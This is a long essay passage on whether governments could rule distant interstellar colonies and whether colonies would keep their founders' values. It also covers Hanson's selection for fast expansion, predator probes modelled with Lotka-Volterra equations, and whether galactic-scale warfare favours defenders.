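| 50,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 150,000 years | 100 million years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 7.5 million years | 5 billion years |

To such minds, an exchange with the nearest stars would seem to take longer than all of recorded history. They would find even a single planetary system difficult to govern. Sunlight takes just over eight minutes to reach the Earth, which they would experience as nearly six days. Speeding up the minds at home would let them draft a reply sooner, but the signal would take just as long to arrive.

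Message delays would matter less to slow minds. In Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Where are the aliens?*, the researcher Anders Sandberg describes a hypothesis that advanced civilisations lie dormant for trillions of years, until the universe is colder and a given amount of energy allows more computation. Critics have strongly disputed the physics behind it. But if a colony did sleep for that long, an order that arrived 2,000 years late could still influence almost everything it did. The difficulty of governing a colony therefore depends on how much happens there while messages are travelling.

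### Law without a sovereign

Even an order that arrives quickly needs some authority behind it. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people who cannot trust one another need a "Leviathan", a common power strong enough to keep the peace. The science magazine Nautilus applies this argument to the security dilemma in international relations. States build weapons only to defend themselves, their neighbours, unsure of their intentions, do the same, and war becomes more likely although nobody wanted it.

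Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a philosophy blog, discusses Émile Torres's argument that nobody can create a Leviathan (a central power that keeps the peace) for interstellar space, so colonies will end up in a war of all against all. The delays above and Forethought's argument about punishing distant aggressors support the claim that no Leviathan is possible, but war does not follow so easily. A colony can have a strong government without any government above it, and the blog points out that norms and informal hierarchies keep order in some small stateless societies. Whether neighbouring colonies would fight also depends on how easily one could conquer another.

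Existing law assumes that states can supervise what they send into space. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) examines the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has 110 parties, including every state able to launch spacecraft. Article II forbids states to claim territory in space. But under Article VIII they keep jurisdiction over the objects and people they launch, and under Article VI they must give private missions "authorization and continuing supervision". A state could therefore own a probe orbiting another star and be legally required to supervise it, without owning any of the ground it mines.

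The treaty does not fit self-copying machines well. Article VIII covers objects that people land or construct on another world, but its drafters considered interstellar travel a remote possibility and did not specify who has jurisdiction over a copy that another copy built from a distant asteroid. The treaty does not help with enforcement either. Haqq-Misra notes that, on a strict reading, Article IV bans weapons of any kind beyond Earth orbit, so a government could hardly send a military force lawfully to a disobedient colony.

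One proposed reinterpretation, the celestial subjectivity model, takes "outer space" to mean the space beyond one's home planet, wherever that is. Colonists on another world could then remain bound by the treaty, but in the same way as people on Earth, which would make them equals under the law and not subjects of the state that sent them.

Haqq-Misra doubts that new institutions will fill the gap. From the history of treaties on the Moon, the seabed and Antarctica, he draws three working hypotheses: major spacefaring states will oppose any new body with authority over them, some will refuse compulsory resource sharing, and too few will join new space treaties for the treaties to matter. He adds that any plan for interstellar government must be technically possible and politically achievable from the present, and that a mission must be able to sustain itself over many generations. He also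 expects communication delays to force some autonomy on interstellar missions.

He presents the historical lessons as tentative, and they concern states on Earth, so they are weak evidence about a civilisation with one government. But the delays would constrain any government. Three exchanges of messages with a star ten light-years away would take at least 60 years, longer than the Outer Space Treaty has lasted so far.

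*Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, a forum post written for the research group Arb Research, makes the bolder claim that no government in the Solar System could effectively rule colonies for long beyond, at most, the closest handful of stars. For support, it cites Kevin Kohler's essay *Cosmic Anarchy and Its Consequences*, which it calls powerful but not completely conclusive. "Anarchy" here means that the civilisations that grew from the colonies would each be sovereign, with no shared government to prevent a war between them.

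The post suggests that a government which cared most about power might therefore send machines to collect resources and bring them home, rather than found settlements. Transport would waste much of what they collected, the machines would be easier to attack than a developed colony, and the government would have to survive until the cargo arrived. The machines would also have to copy themselves to reach many stars. The government would then have to rely on distant replicators never turning into settlements, and it could enforce that no better than it could govern colonists. If it could design machines that reliable, it could presumably design reliable colonies too, and one reader of the post made a similar point.

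### Empires that governed by letter

People have governed across long delays before. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that political authority once travelled no faster than a messenger, and that ancient Israelite communities relied on runners to carry laws, warnings and news of the new moon from Jerusalem. In the eighteenth century, a letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta by sail, so an official who asked for instructions waited about a year for a reply. Britain still built an empire in India by giving officials there wide discretion and judging them afterwards.

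The comparison is reasonable for the nearest stars. An official ten light-years away who asked for instructions would wait 20 years for a reply. That is most of a career, but a government can last that long. At 1,000 light-years, the wait would be 2,000 years, which is longer than almost any state has survived.

Delay is only one reason interstellar colonies would be harder to govern than overseas ones. A sailing ship could carry soldiers as fast as letters, whereas an interstellar force would usually travel much more slowly than the order it was meant to enforce. Colonial officials often hoped to return home with money and a reputation, so the government could reward or disgrace them, but few interstellar colonists would ever come back. Overseas colonies also tended to depend on the home country for manufactured goods, new settlers and protection from rival empires. Haqq-Misra similarly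 contrasts Mars, which supply ships from Earth could reach about every 26 months, with an interstellar mission, which has to support itself from the beginning. A colony founded by a von Neumann probe can by definition make everything it needs.

Waller (2024) uses small colonial settlements on Earth to ask what kinds of authoritarian government might develop in space. He expects permanent settlements to need local government, perhaps run by partnerships between states and private companies. He considers human settlement in the medium term, so his comparison is more relevant to who would rule inside a colony than to whether anyone could rule it from another star.

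A civilisation with von Neumann probes might have more control over its agents than any empire had. The British government could only choose its colonial governors, whereas the builders of a probe might be able to design its mind, inspect its motives and send copies of one they trusted to every destination.

### Influence that does not depend on force

The home civilisation could keep broadcasting advice even if it had no power to enforce it. Colonists might follow the advice because they respected the sender, because their constitution required it or because it was useful. They would have to allow for its age, since a message that reaches a colony 1,000 light-years away was sent 1,000 years earlier, perhaps by a government that has since fallen. They would also need proof that it was genuine. A cryptographic signature could show that the sender held the right key, but not that the sender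 had obtained it legitimately.

Trade in information gives the home civilisation some leverage. Designs, discoveries and works of art can be sent at the speed of light, and sending them takes far fewer resources than sending matter. Nobody could enforce a contract, but either side could withhold the next delivery if the other cheated. Over a million years, a colony 1,000 light-years away could complete 500 such exchanges, enough for both sides to build a reputation. The leverage lasts only while each side has something the other cannot easily produce. A colony of fast minds could do two million years of thinking during a single 2,000-year exchange, and would probably make most discoveries itself before it could get them by trade.

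A shared origin might give the home civilisation some lasting influence over its colonies. If the colonists begin with the same goals and ways of reasoning as the people at home, both may make the same decision without having to communicate. The home civilisation could even send digital copies of its leaders, or simulations that colonists could consult to predict what people at home would say. These would answer immediately, but they would represent the leaders as they were at launch and become less reliable as the people at home changed their minds. The colony and the home civilisation would stay in agreement only if both stopped changing, or if the colony were close enough to receive regular updates.

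### The difference between before and after launch

The home civilisation's influence therefore depends heavily on when it acts. Before the first launch, its engineers can change a probe's instructions in one place and test the result, and every later copy may inherit the change. After launch, colonists can ignore any correction they do not want. In the example with ten-light-year hops, a correction made 6,000 years later would have to reach 1,024 colonies. Once the probes have filled the galaxy, a correction might take up to 100,000 years to reach all 250 billion colonies.

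In the podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Sandberg concludes that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so they may want to decide beforehand on some things that should hold for all their descendants. He and Armstrong argue that an expansion with few generations would be easier to control centrally. They also consider a civilisation whose probes follow unchangeable instructions set by a single decision-maker. That decision-maker could determine what happens in billions of star systems without ever being able to send them an effective order.

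The size of this early influence would depend on whether the copies keep their instructions and whether those instructions work in situations nobody foresaw. The influence also includes the builders' mistakes, since an error in the first design spreads as widely as a wise decision. By the time anyone at home notices the results, the colonies may have acted on the error for thousands of years.

The builders must decide before launch whether to allow later corrections. Installing a receiver and programming the probes to obey it would give later generations at home some control, but also give some to anyone who seized the transmitter or stole the cryptographic keys. Leaving the receiver out would prevent such hijacking, but then nobody at home could correct the builders' mistakes by radio.

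## Would distant colonies keep the values they were sent with?

Once the home civilisation can no longer correct its colonies, their values might stay the same for ever or might just as easily keep changing. After Rome lost its western provinces, the Latin spoken there turned into French, Spanish and several other languages. Expansion would make values permanent only if colonies copied them far more faithfully than people have ever copied a language or a religion. Those values would also have to survive competition among colonies, even if other values spread faster.

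Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They do not argue that anyone will or should do this.

### Storing values without errors

People have always had to pass on their values by teaching them or writing them down, and later readers interpret the words in their own way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AGI to remove much of this ambiguity, because a civilisation could store whole minds, such as digital emulations of the founders or artificial minds built to give clear judgments on new situations. If a colony faced a question that its constitution did not cover, it could start up a stored mind and ask it.

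A stored mind is a long string of bits. Computers can protect bits by keeping several copies of each one and going by the majority. In a discussion of the work, Finnveden estimated how many copies would keep a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) intact for a billion years. A petabyte is ten times what Armstrong and Sandberg allow for the connections in a human brain. Finnveden used an error rate for ordinary computer memory, at which each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day.

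1. With one copy, a bit has only a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving a billion years unchanged, because exp(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹) is about 0.004.
2. With three copies, which the computer resets to the majority value once a day, the stored value changes only if two copies flip on the same day. The daily chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²². Roughly two million bits of the petabyte would still change.
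3. With five copies, three must flip on the same day. The daily chance falls to 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3 × 10⁻³², and the chance that even one bit of the petabyte changes in a billion years is about one in 10,000.

Finnveden suggests keeping this store at five separate sites to guard against accidents that destroy a whole computer. If each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any day, and the others replace it within a day, the chance of losing all five at once over a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. Protecting one petabyte for that long takes 25 petabytes of storage.

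A dormant probe could not check its memory every day. If it compared its copies only on arrival, after a 100-year flight, each copy of a bit would have a 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of having flipped at the same error rate. The table applies Finnveden's method to the earlier example of ten-light-year hops, in which the farthest colony is 10,000 generations from home.

| Copies of each bit | Errors expected per flight | Errors expected over 10,000 flights in a row | Errors expected in settling 250 billion systems |
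|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.013 | 130 | 3.3 billion |
| 7 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00025 | 6,300 |
| 9 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 |

If each probe carried nine copies of the founders' instructions, probes could settle the whole galaxy, probably without a single bit of the instructions changing in flight. At the density of DNA, nine one-petabyte copies would weigh less than a tenth of a milligram, so even a 30-gram replicator could carry them. Radiation in deep space would flip bits more often than it does on Earth, but even at 100 times Earth's error rate, each extra pair of copies would cut the number of errors several thousandfold.

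The calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. It would not hold if a burst of radiation damaged all nine copies at once, or if the program that counts the votes had a fault. Finnveden also points out that error correction doesn't help if the storage material itself wears out, as when an entire magnetic drive loses its magnetism. He expects a civilisation to keep its data safe by regularly moving it to new hardware. A probe on a five-million-year flight to Andromeda would have to do this itself, with the materials it carried.

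### Minds that keep learning

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that perfect storage does not guarantee that values stay the same. A colony's AI has to learn about its new star system and adapt its methods. If its goals are stored in a separate file that learning never changes, protecting the file protects the goals. Human values, however, seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, any of which new experience can alter. If AI systems are similar, the goals of some may change as they do their work.

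The three suggest ways to contain such value drift. For an important decision, a colony could start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needs to know, and follow its judgment. To reduce the influence of any one way of presenting the facts, it could brief several copies differently and have them debate. It could periodically reset AI systems that do routine jobs. Systems that need long experience could work under supervisors with less experience, which would have had less opportunity to drift.

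A majority vote among many copies would correct for random drift. If 101 copies judge a case and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted to the wrong answer, the chance that most are wrong is about 10⁻²⁴. But voting makes a wrong decision more likely when the copies share a weakness. If a clever but mistaken argument has a 60 per cent chance of persuading each copy, it has a 98 per cent chance of persuading a majority.

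Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, raised an objection of this kind. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new arrangement of matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, and it is convincing only because of a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in that civilisation. Everyone adopts the new design, and the civilisation ends up producing something other than pleasure, even though no bit of its stored goal has changed.

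Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had mentioned the extreme remedy of forbidding all reasoning that might shift values, even if this halted philosophy. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably recognised such reasoning. Locking in a specific design instead of the general goal would not solve the problem either, because the design might be poor from the start.

Finnveden largely agreed. He wrote that it is an open question how reliably a civilisation would reason if it wanted to keep thinking about its values. It could repeat its reasoning under different conditions and have many different people and AIs review each argument, and he guessed that a competent civilisation would usually get things right where a right answer exists. A civilisation that preferred safety could give nearly all its AIs narrow jobs, let a few work on technology and allow none to do philosophy, though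 Finnveden thought this would be a bad idea. Dai replied that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so the two are hard to separate. He also argued that the value lost through lock-in matters more than whether lock-in is feasible, since a method that sacrificed 99 per cent of the future's value would hardly be worth using.

Interstellar distance makes Dai's problem harder. On one planet, critics can examine a new argument before everyone acts on it. A colony 1,000 light-years from home would wait 2,000 years for a reply from critics there, and it might meet thousands of such arguments in that time. If all the colonies share the flaw and meet the same argument, they may all make the same mistake and end up with the same values as each other, though not the founders'. If chance determines which arguments each colony meets, and in what order, the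 colonies' values will drift apart.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. Their argument is strong for copying an AI's values, but weaker for preserving them as the AI learns. They also assume that the builders can give an AI the intended values, which they describe as an unsolved problem. If the builders fail, accurate copying will preserve the wrong values.

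### Selection at the frontier

Even colonies whose values never change can compete, and the winners' values then spread at the expense of the others. In 1998, Hanson worked out where this might lead. He assumed that colonists' values differ or can mutate, that each colony chooses its own strategy, and that the first to land in an empty star system keeps it because nobody can enforce an earlier claim. He also assumed that technology has stopped improving and that the race has lasted long enough for the fast colonisers to pull ahead of the slow ones.

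Suppose that, on average, two probes from each colony at the front survive to found new colonies. Some colonists could then launch a little earlier or send their probes farther, lose more of them, and still maintain their numbers. Their descendants would reach empty stars first, while the others would arrive at occupied systems. This would continue until nobody at the front could go any faster without dying out. At that point, only one probe per colony would survive on average, however many the colony launched.

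Colonists in such a race would sacrifice almost anything for an advantage. Hanson calculates that they would value a trillion plain probes no more highly than a million probes twice as penetrating, or a thousand probes four times as penetrating.

Any goal that takes extra time at each stop puts a lineage behind in the race. In the earlier example of ten-light-year hops, each probe takes 500 years to copy itself. Suppose a rival lineage takes 505 years because it spends about 1 per cent of its time on music, science or the happiness of its inhabitants. After 10,000 stops, it is 50,000 years late. When the faster lineage reaches the far side of the galaxy, the slower one is still about 830 light-years behind and finds every good system occupied.

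Hanson's later essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes what life at the front might be like after a million years of colonisation. Colonists would spend little on luxuries, develop each system as fast as they could, and ignore what happened to it once their probes had left. Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness in their lives, as people have through most of history, despite its hardships. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

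The outcome depends on what people do during a limited period that begins when competitive interstellar settlement becomes possible. While the economy around the Sun is growing quickly, richer and more advanced forces from home can overrun colonists who disobey. As growth slows, such reprisals become harder. Once enough colonists with varied aims are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home no longer influence them. Expansion would be slow if, until then and for long afterwards, a strong government held every colonist to one standard personality that favoured slow expansion.

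Selection of this kind requires the colonies to inherit their values fairly accurately. Hanson says his analysis needs personalities that are stable enough from one generation to the next, enough variation among them, and enough generations. If every colony copied a single founder perfectly, there would be no variation to select from. But if ten founders with different values each copied themselves perfectly, selection would be very efficient, because the fastest of the ten would stay the fastest.

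### Colonists who stay behind

Selection for speed acts at the front, but most colonies would eventually lie far behind it. In his 1998 paper, Hanson expected those regions to be nearly empty, because colonists who fell behind would leave as soon as they could to chase the front, abandoning large amounts of slower-growing resources.

The later essay revises this account, because a lineage can stay competitive even if it occasionally diverts a tiny share of its resources to colonists who remain where they are. Those colonists could develop their own system, send probes to nearby abandoned systems and fill the whole region. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed system can repel invaders, so the first colonists to remain in a system would keep it permanently.

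The race selects against leaving anyone behind, but only weakly. The values of those who stay could therefore be almost anything, depending on accidents in how the front colonists' behaviour was programmed and varied. Long after the front has passed, a region could contain many different societies, each secure in its own system. All would descend from colonists who cared mainly about speed, but they need not share that aim.

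### Goals that can wait

Carl Shulman, replying on his blog to the first of Hanson's models, argues that colonists can race now and pursue their real goals later. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. If the Eudaimonians stopped to build happy societies along the way, they would lose. But they could copy the Locusts' strategy until their probes had reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then build those societies.

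The Eudaimonians' probes must carry an extra instruction to pursue happiness later. A probe already needs a huge store of data for its AI, maps and technical knowledge, and Shulman suggests that the instruction might enlarge this store by one part in a billion. Because data is only a small part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow the expansion by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a smaller effect than that of a chance difference in the spacing of stars.

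In an infinite universe, even this handicap would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts could have surrounded them. But the event horizon limits the race to some billions of light-years, which Shulman concludes is too short for selection to take effect. He also expects the Eudaimonians to waste less towards the end, because burning a star system's resources for a slight gain in speed makes sense only while many empty systems lie ahead.

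His reply works best for goals that can be postponed. A civilisation that cared about the welfare of the colonists at the front, or about leaving some systems untouched, could not postpone those aims without abandoning them. One reader also objected that the argument assumes no mutant with different goals appears within the front and does better.

The risk from mutation is greater than the tiny speed difference suggests. For billions of years, a Eudaimonian probe would behave exactly like a Locust. Its final instruction, like the extra object F in von Neumann's scheme, is not needed for reproduction. If an error deleted it, the probe would found just as many colonies. Competition would neither favour the error nor remove it, so the founders' goals would depend entirely on error correction. Shulman and *AGI and Lock-in* make the same point about digital copying, and if the figures for nine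 copies are even roughly right, the instruction would survive. The colonists might still interpret it differently by the time they obeyed it, which is again a question about learning.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's model assumes short hops, and therefore many generations, while their plan uses a very high fan-out. In the extreme case, at most two rounds of colonisation separate the original culture from any colony. A variant that founds 1 per cent more colonies per generation than its rivals gains only 2 per cent on them in two generations. At that rate, a variant that starts as one colony in a billion would need about 2,100 generations to become the majority.

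Much of this disagreement is about engineering. Hanson assumes that no probe can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in one voyage, so the fastest way to go far is to stop often. Armstrong and Sandberg expect an inert payload to survive such voyages. If they are right, the founders could avoid most of the selection that Hanson describes, but they would still face competition from other launchers, because even a single round of launches gives most of the stars to whoever sends fast probes first. Colonies could also change after they had settled, even with a high fan-out, because a colony two generations from home might still have billions of years to reconsider its values.

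### Errors that break the machine

Copying errors might build up until probes stop working, a problem known in biology as the error catastrophe. *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?* (Kowald, 2015) assumes only that a probe has finite resources, a finite lifespan and parts of finite accuracy. It concludes that even the best design would eventually fail, so each civilisation would be surrounded by only a small sphere of probes.

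The errors can run away because a probe makes the tools that make the next probe. In a simple version, each generation adds a new error *a* and also passes on *b* times the error it inherited:

*e*<sub>next</sub> = *a* + *b* × *e*.

Suppose each generation multiplies the error in the values it inherits by *b* and adds a new error *a*. If *b* is less than 1, the total error levels off at *a*/(1 − *b*). With *a* = 0.1 per cent and *b* = 0.5, it never exceeds 0.2 per cent. If *b* is greater than 1, the error grows without limit. With the same *a* and *b* = 1.1, it reaches 100 per cent after about 48 generations, less than 500 light-years from the origin if each hop is ten light-years. After three generations it is only 0.3 per cent, so if each probe launched enough copies, they could fill a galaxy before the errors became serious.

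The outcome depends on *b*, which designers can partly control. Ellery suggests precise measurement and calibration, which would make *b* small. If a new machine tool checks its work against the wavelength of a particular kind of light, which is the same around every star, it does not inherit the inaccuracy of the tool that made it. Life is also evidence that catastrophe is not inevitable. Bacteria have limited resources, short lives and imperfect parts, yet their lineages have lasted for billions of years, partly because the worst copies die. Letting the worst probes die would keep the rest working, but it would preserve whatever helps them reproduce, and the founders' other values might be lost.

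### Mutants that eat their ancestors

The other warning is that probes could mutate and begin to use related probes as raw material. A finished probe contains refined metal and working parts, so dismantling one may be the easiest way to build another. Some astronomers have suggested that such predators would keep the number of probes low, which would explain why nobody has seen any.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this with the equations that ecologists use for foxes and rabbits. Let *x* be the number of original probes at a star and *y* the number of predators. In the basic form,

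d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* and d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y*.

The originals multiply at rate α, and the predators eat them at a rate that depends on β. The predators multiply by eating, at a rate that depends on δ, and break down at rate γ. Forgan simulated 500 stars in the part of the galaxy most suitable for life, with both kinds of probe travelling between neighbouring stars. In most runs, he also limited the number of originals each star could support.

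At first, the two populations rose and fell in cycles of about nine million years. When all the stars had the same properties, the cycles died away. For a single star with room for 20,000 originals, Forgan's figures give an equilibrium of about 1,000 originals and 430 predators. When resources varied from star to star, the numbers kept fluctuating. Forgan concluded that enough probes would survive in every case to leave the galaxy's silence unexplained.

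His predators starve when there are no originals left to eat. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider this unrealistic, because a mutant that has learned to eat probes would probably still be able to mine asteroids. They add a term *Ay* for the mutants' growth on raw material, and a small term *Bx* for originals that turn into mutants:

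d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx* and d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*.

If *A* is greater than γ, the mutants multiply even without prey. Because *y* never stops growing, it eventually exceeds (α − *B*)/β, and the originals then decline until they die out. The same happens if *B* is zero and the mutation occurs only once. The mutants then spread about as fast as the originals would have. This makes little difference to anyone looking for alien probes, but it matters greatly to the founders, because the expansion continues without any of the probes they designed.

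Chen and colleagues also advise against designing probes to shut down when they no longer recognise the original design as their own kind, because linking recognition to feeding might produce mutants that eat only the originals. The number of probes would then stop growing exponentially. This advice is sensible if the goal is to have as many probes as possible, but a home civilisation that cared about its values would probably prefer the shutdown code, even if it limited the expansion.

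None of these equations shows that predators would win. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), Wiley points out that the originals are always moving outwards at top speed. Predators start later, must also stop to copy themselves, and can chase their prey in only one direction at a time, so they would have a hard time catching the originals, as Nicholson and Forgan summarise the argument. This protects the front but not the settled colonies behind it, which stay in one place. Those colonies are safe only if they can defend themselves, in which case β is close to zero and the originals keep growing. The outcome also depends on the mutation rate. Forgan and Chen's team assume that mutants appear, but the table of copying errors suggests that engineers could make some kinds of mutation extremely rare.

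### One set of values, many, or the fastest

The colonies would share one fixed set of values only if the first probes all carried it, either because one group launched them all or because rival groups had agreed on a compromise. The colonies would also have to copy those values with enough redundancy and respond to new arguments in the same way. They could do this by refusing to reconsider their values, or by reasoning so well that they all reached the same conclusions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think colonies could converge through reasoning if there are moral truths that any careful thinker would discover, though the founders might not have recognised the values the colonies ended up sharing.

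If several groups launch probes and each copies its own values accurately, the more likely result is many fixed sets of values. Finnveden thinks such a world could become stable if each power made itself stable and defence was much easier than attack. A single founder could also produce many sets if its colonies thought independently for a million years and then stopped changing. Each colony's values would then be fixed, but this would not count as value lock-in if the colonies together held a wider range of values than people did before the launch. Expansion would lead to permanent change in values if the colonies never stopped revising them and their reasoning did not converge.

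Values would converge on fast expansion only if the colonists' values varied, expansion took thousands of short hops, and no agreement was strong enough to restrain the colonists at the frontier. The losing values would also have to put their holders at a disadvantage at every stop, and goals that can be postponed would barely do so. Even then, the convergence would be strongest at the frontier and would last only while there were empty systems left to reach.

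## Could settled star systems be conquered or destroyed later?

Once probes have reached the last empty star systems, ownership can change only if owners trade systems or give them away, or if somebody takes or destroys them. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first settlers can keep theirs, and their values persist there. If attackers usually win, systems can change hands many times in later wars.

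MacAskill argues in an essay for Forethought that ownership of star systems could become permanent. Conquest has changed the political map throughout history, and whenever technology favoured defenders, as castles and trenches once did, attackers eventually found a way to overcome it. He thinks this pattern could end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented essentially everything it can. If defence has the advantage then, no later invention will remove it, and even weak owners could hold their stars indefinitely. Owners would also need this advantage in the years before maturity, because a conqueror who took their stars earlier would keep them.

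Trade and gifts could still spread a colony's values, as MacAskill concedes, but the number of stars the colony could buy would depend on what it initially owned.

### Attacking a neighbouring star

For a civilisation with a Dyson swarm, sending an army to another star takes little energy. A fusion ship that brakes from 0.5*c* to stop at its destination must weigh about 680 times as much at launch as the force it lands, according to Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket equation, so landing 1,000 tons of machines means launching 680,000 tons. A swarm around a star like the Sun could supply the launch energy in about 0.15 seconds, even if the launcher wasted half of it.

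The invaders' difficulties begin on arrival, because the defenders have their own swarm. To match that swarm's energy output for one second, the invaders would have to burn about 400 million tons of fusion fuel. Bringing that much fuel at 0.5*c* would mean launching some 270 billion tons.

Braking also makes the fleet easy to see. If the 1,000-ton force took a year to stop, its engines would release more than 300 times as much power as humanity now uses, and their exhaust would point towards the defenders. The science channel Kurzgesagt calls an interstellar invasion futile, because the journey would take decades or centuries and the target would have plenty of time to prepare.

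A single replicator would be much harder to spot than an army. With the same engine, a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of only 20 kilograms, and a year-long braking burn would average about 200 megawatts, the output of a small power station. The replicator could land on a comet far from the star and build an army there. Defenders would therefore have to watch the small bodies in their own system as well as the space around it. But they could also store their plans and values in replicators hidden in thousands of comets. An attacker who destroyed every city and power station would still have to find all the hidden replicators.

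An attacker who only wants to destroy a settled system doesn't have to slow down on arrival. One kilogram moving at 0.9*c* carries the energy of about 28 million tons of TNT. If the projectile travels at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, a defender *d* light-years away who sees the launch has *d*/*v* − *d* years to respond, the same interval that a home civilisation has for recalling a probe. A laser beam gives no warning, but the attacker has to aim it using information that will be 2*d* years old when the beam arrives, because light takes *d* years to travel each way.

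| Distance to the target | Warning of a projectile at 0.9*c* | Warning of a projectile at 0.99*c* | Age of a laser's aiming data on arrival | Distance a habitat could shift by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 1.1 years | 37 days | 20 years | 630 million km |
| 1,000 light-years | 110 years | 10 years | 2,000 years | 63 billion km |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 280,000 years | 25,000 years | 5 million years | 17 light-years |

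The last column assumes that a free-flying habitat changes its speed by one kilometre per second just after the light the attacker sees has left it. Even from ten light-years away, the attacker would have to spread the beam so widely that a whole swarm's output would deliver less than a tenth of the intensity of sunlight on Earth. Because a planet cannot dodge, the same beam could blow an Earth-sized one apart within three weeks. Neighbouring colonies can therefore do far more damage to each other's planets than to scattered habitats.

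Defence is harder still within a single planetary system. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum post, cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that giant lasers could strike across the inner Solar System about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth. One commenter cites an estimate that lasers are effective against a target that can react only within about one light-second. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* suggests that a side unable to mount a full assault could still cut off supplies, bomb cargo ships and jam radio signals until its opponent gave up. A star system that makes everything it needs has no outside supply line to cut, but the habitats inside it may depend on one another for supplies.

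### War between galaxies

The most detailed case for defence-dominance, Beren Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), concerns a much larger hypothetical war between a civilisation that controls the whole Milky Way and one that controls Andromeda. Both have reached technological maturity, can use the energy of nearly every star in their galaxy, and are bound by the known laws of physics. Millidge, an AI researcher, says he is not a physicist and may be wrong about particular points.

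In Millidge's scenario, the attacker combines the swarms of a whole galaxy into a laser of about 10³⁵ watts. Blowing up the Earth takes roughly 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in about a millisecond. (He gives ten microseconds, which doesn't fit his figures.) The laser could hit stars, planets and anything else in a regular orbit, because astronomers can predict their positions millions of years ahead.

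In Millidge's scenario, the defenders avoid the attackers' beam by extracting the hydrogen from their stars and distributing it among billions of habitats that change course at random. If a habitat changed its speed by one kilometre per second, the attackers would have to cover a disc 17 light-years in radius, and their beam would be about a thousand times weaker than sunlight on Earth. A change of only one metre per second would not be enough, because the beam would then be about a thousand times stronger than sunlight on Earth.

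The attackers could also fire projectiles, which Millidge calls relativistic kill vehicles. These can look for targets as they approach and steer towards them. But defenders need only blind a projectile's sensors and push it off course. If a projectile travelling at 0.9*c* is pushed sideways at one metre per second when it is a light-year away, it will miss by about 35,000 kilometres, nearly three times the width of the Earth. The push takes about 700 million joules of absorbed light per kilogram of projectile, less than a hundred-millionth of the energy needed to launch each kilogram. In practice, much of the beam would miss such a small, dark target, and the projectile could steer back if its sensors survived.

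Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would almost certainly survive. The war might last for millions or even billions of years, and the attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain. He allows for exceptions if the attacker hates the other civilisation enough to accept the loss, or if it strikes a young civilisation that still keeps everything around its stars.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, drew on this analysis in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expects a "stable patchwork" in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. Even a machine whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would do better to use its own galaxy than to invade another. The division of the universe would then depend mostly on a land grab lasting a few million years. Wiblin adds that defenders need almost perfect monitoring, even under bombardment, to find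 hostile replicators that slip into their galaxy.

An unsigned physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds serious errors in Millidge's argument that space warfare favours defenders, though it accepts that the conclusion may still hold. The largest error concerns diffraction, the spreading of a beam as it travels. Millidge suggests that mirrors thousands of kilometres across could focus a laser on a region a few hundred kilometres in radius in another galaxy. By the standard formula, a mirror 3,000 kilometres across would produce a spot of visible light about ten million kilometres wide, some 25 times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. A Dyson swarm is wide enough to focus the beam more tightly, but its collectors would have to work together with an accuracy finer than a wavelength of light. The review also criticises Millidge's suggestion that defenders could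 shelter behind a black hole, because the black hole's gravity can focus light into the region behind it.

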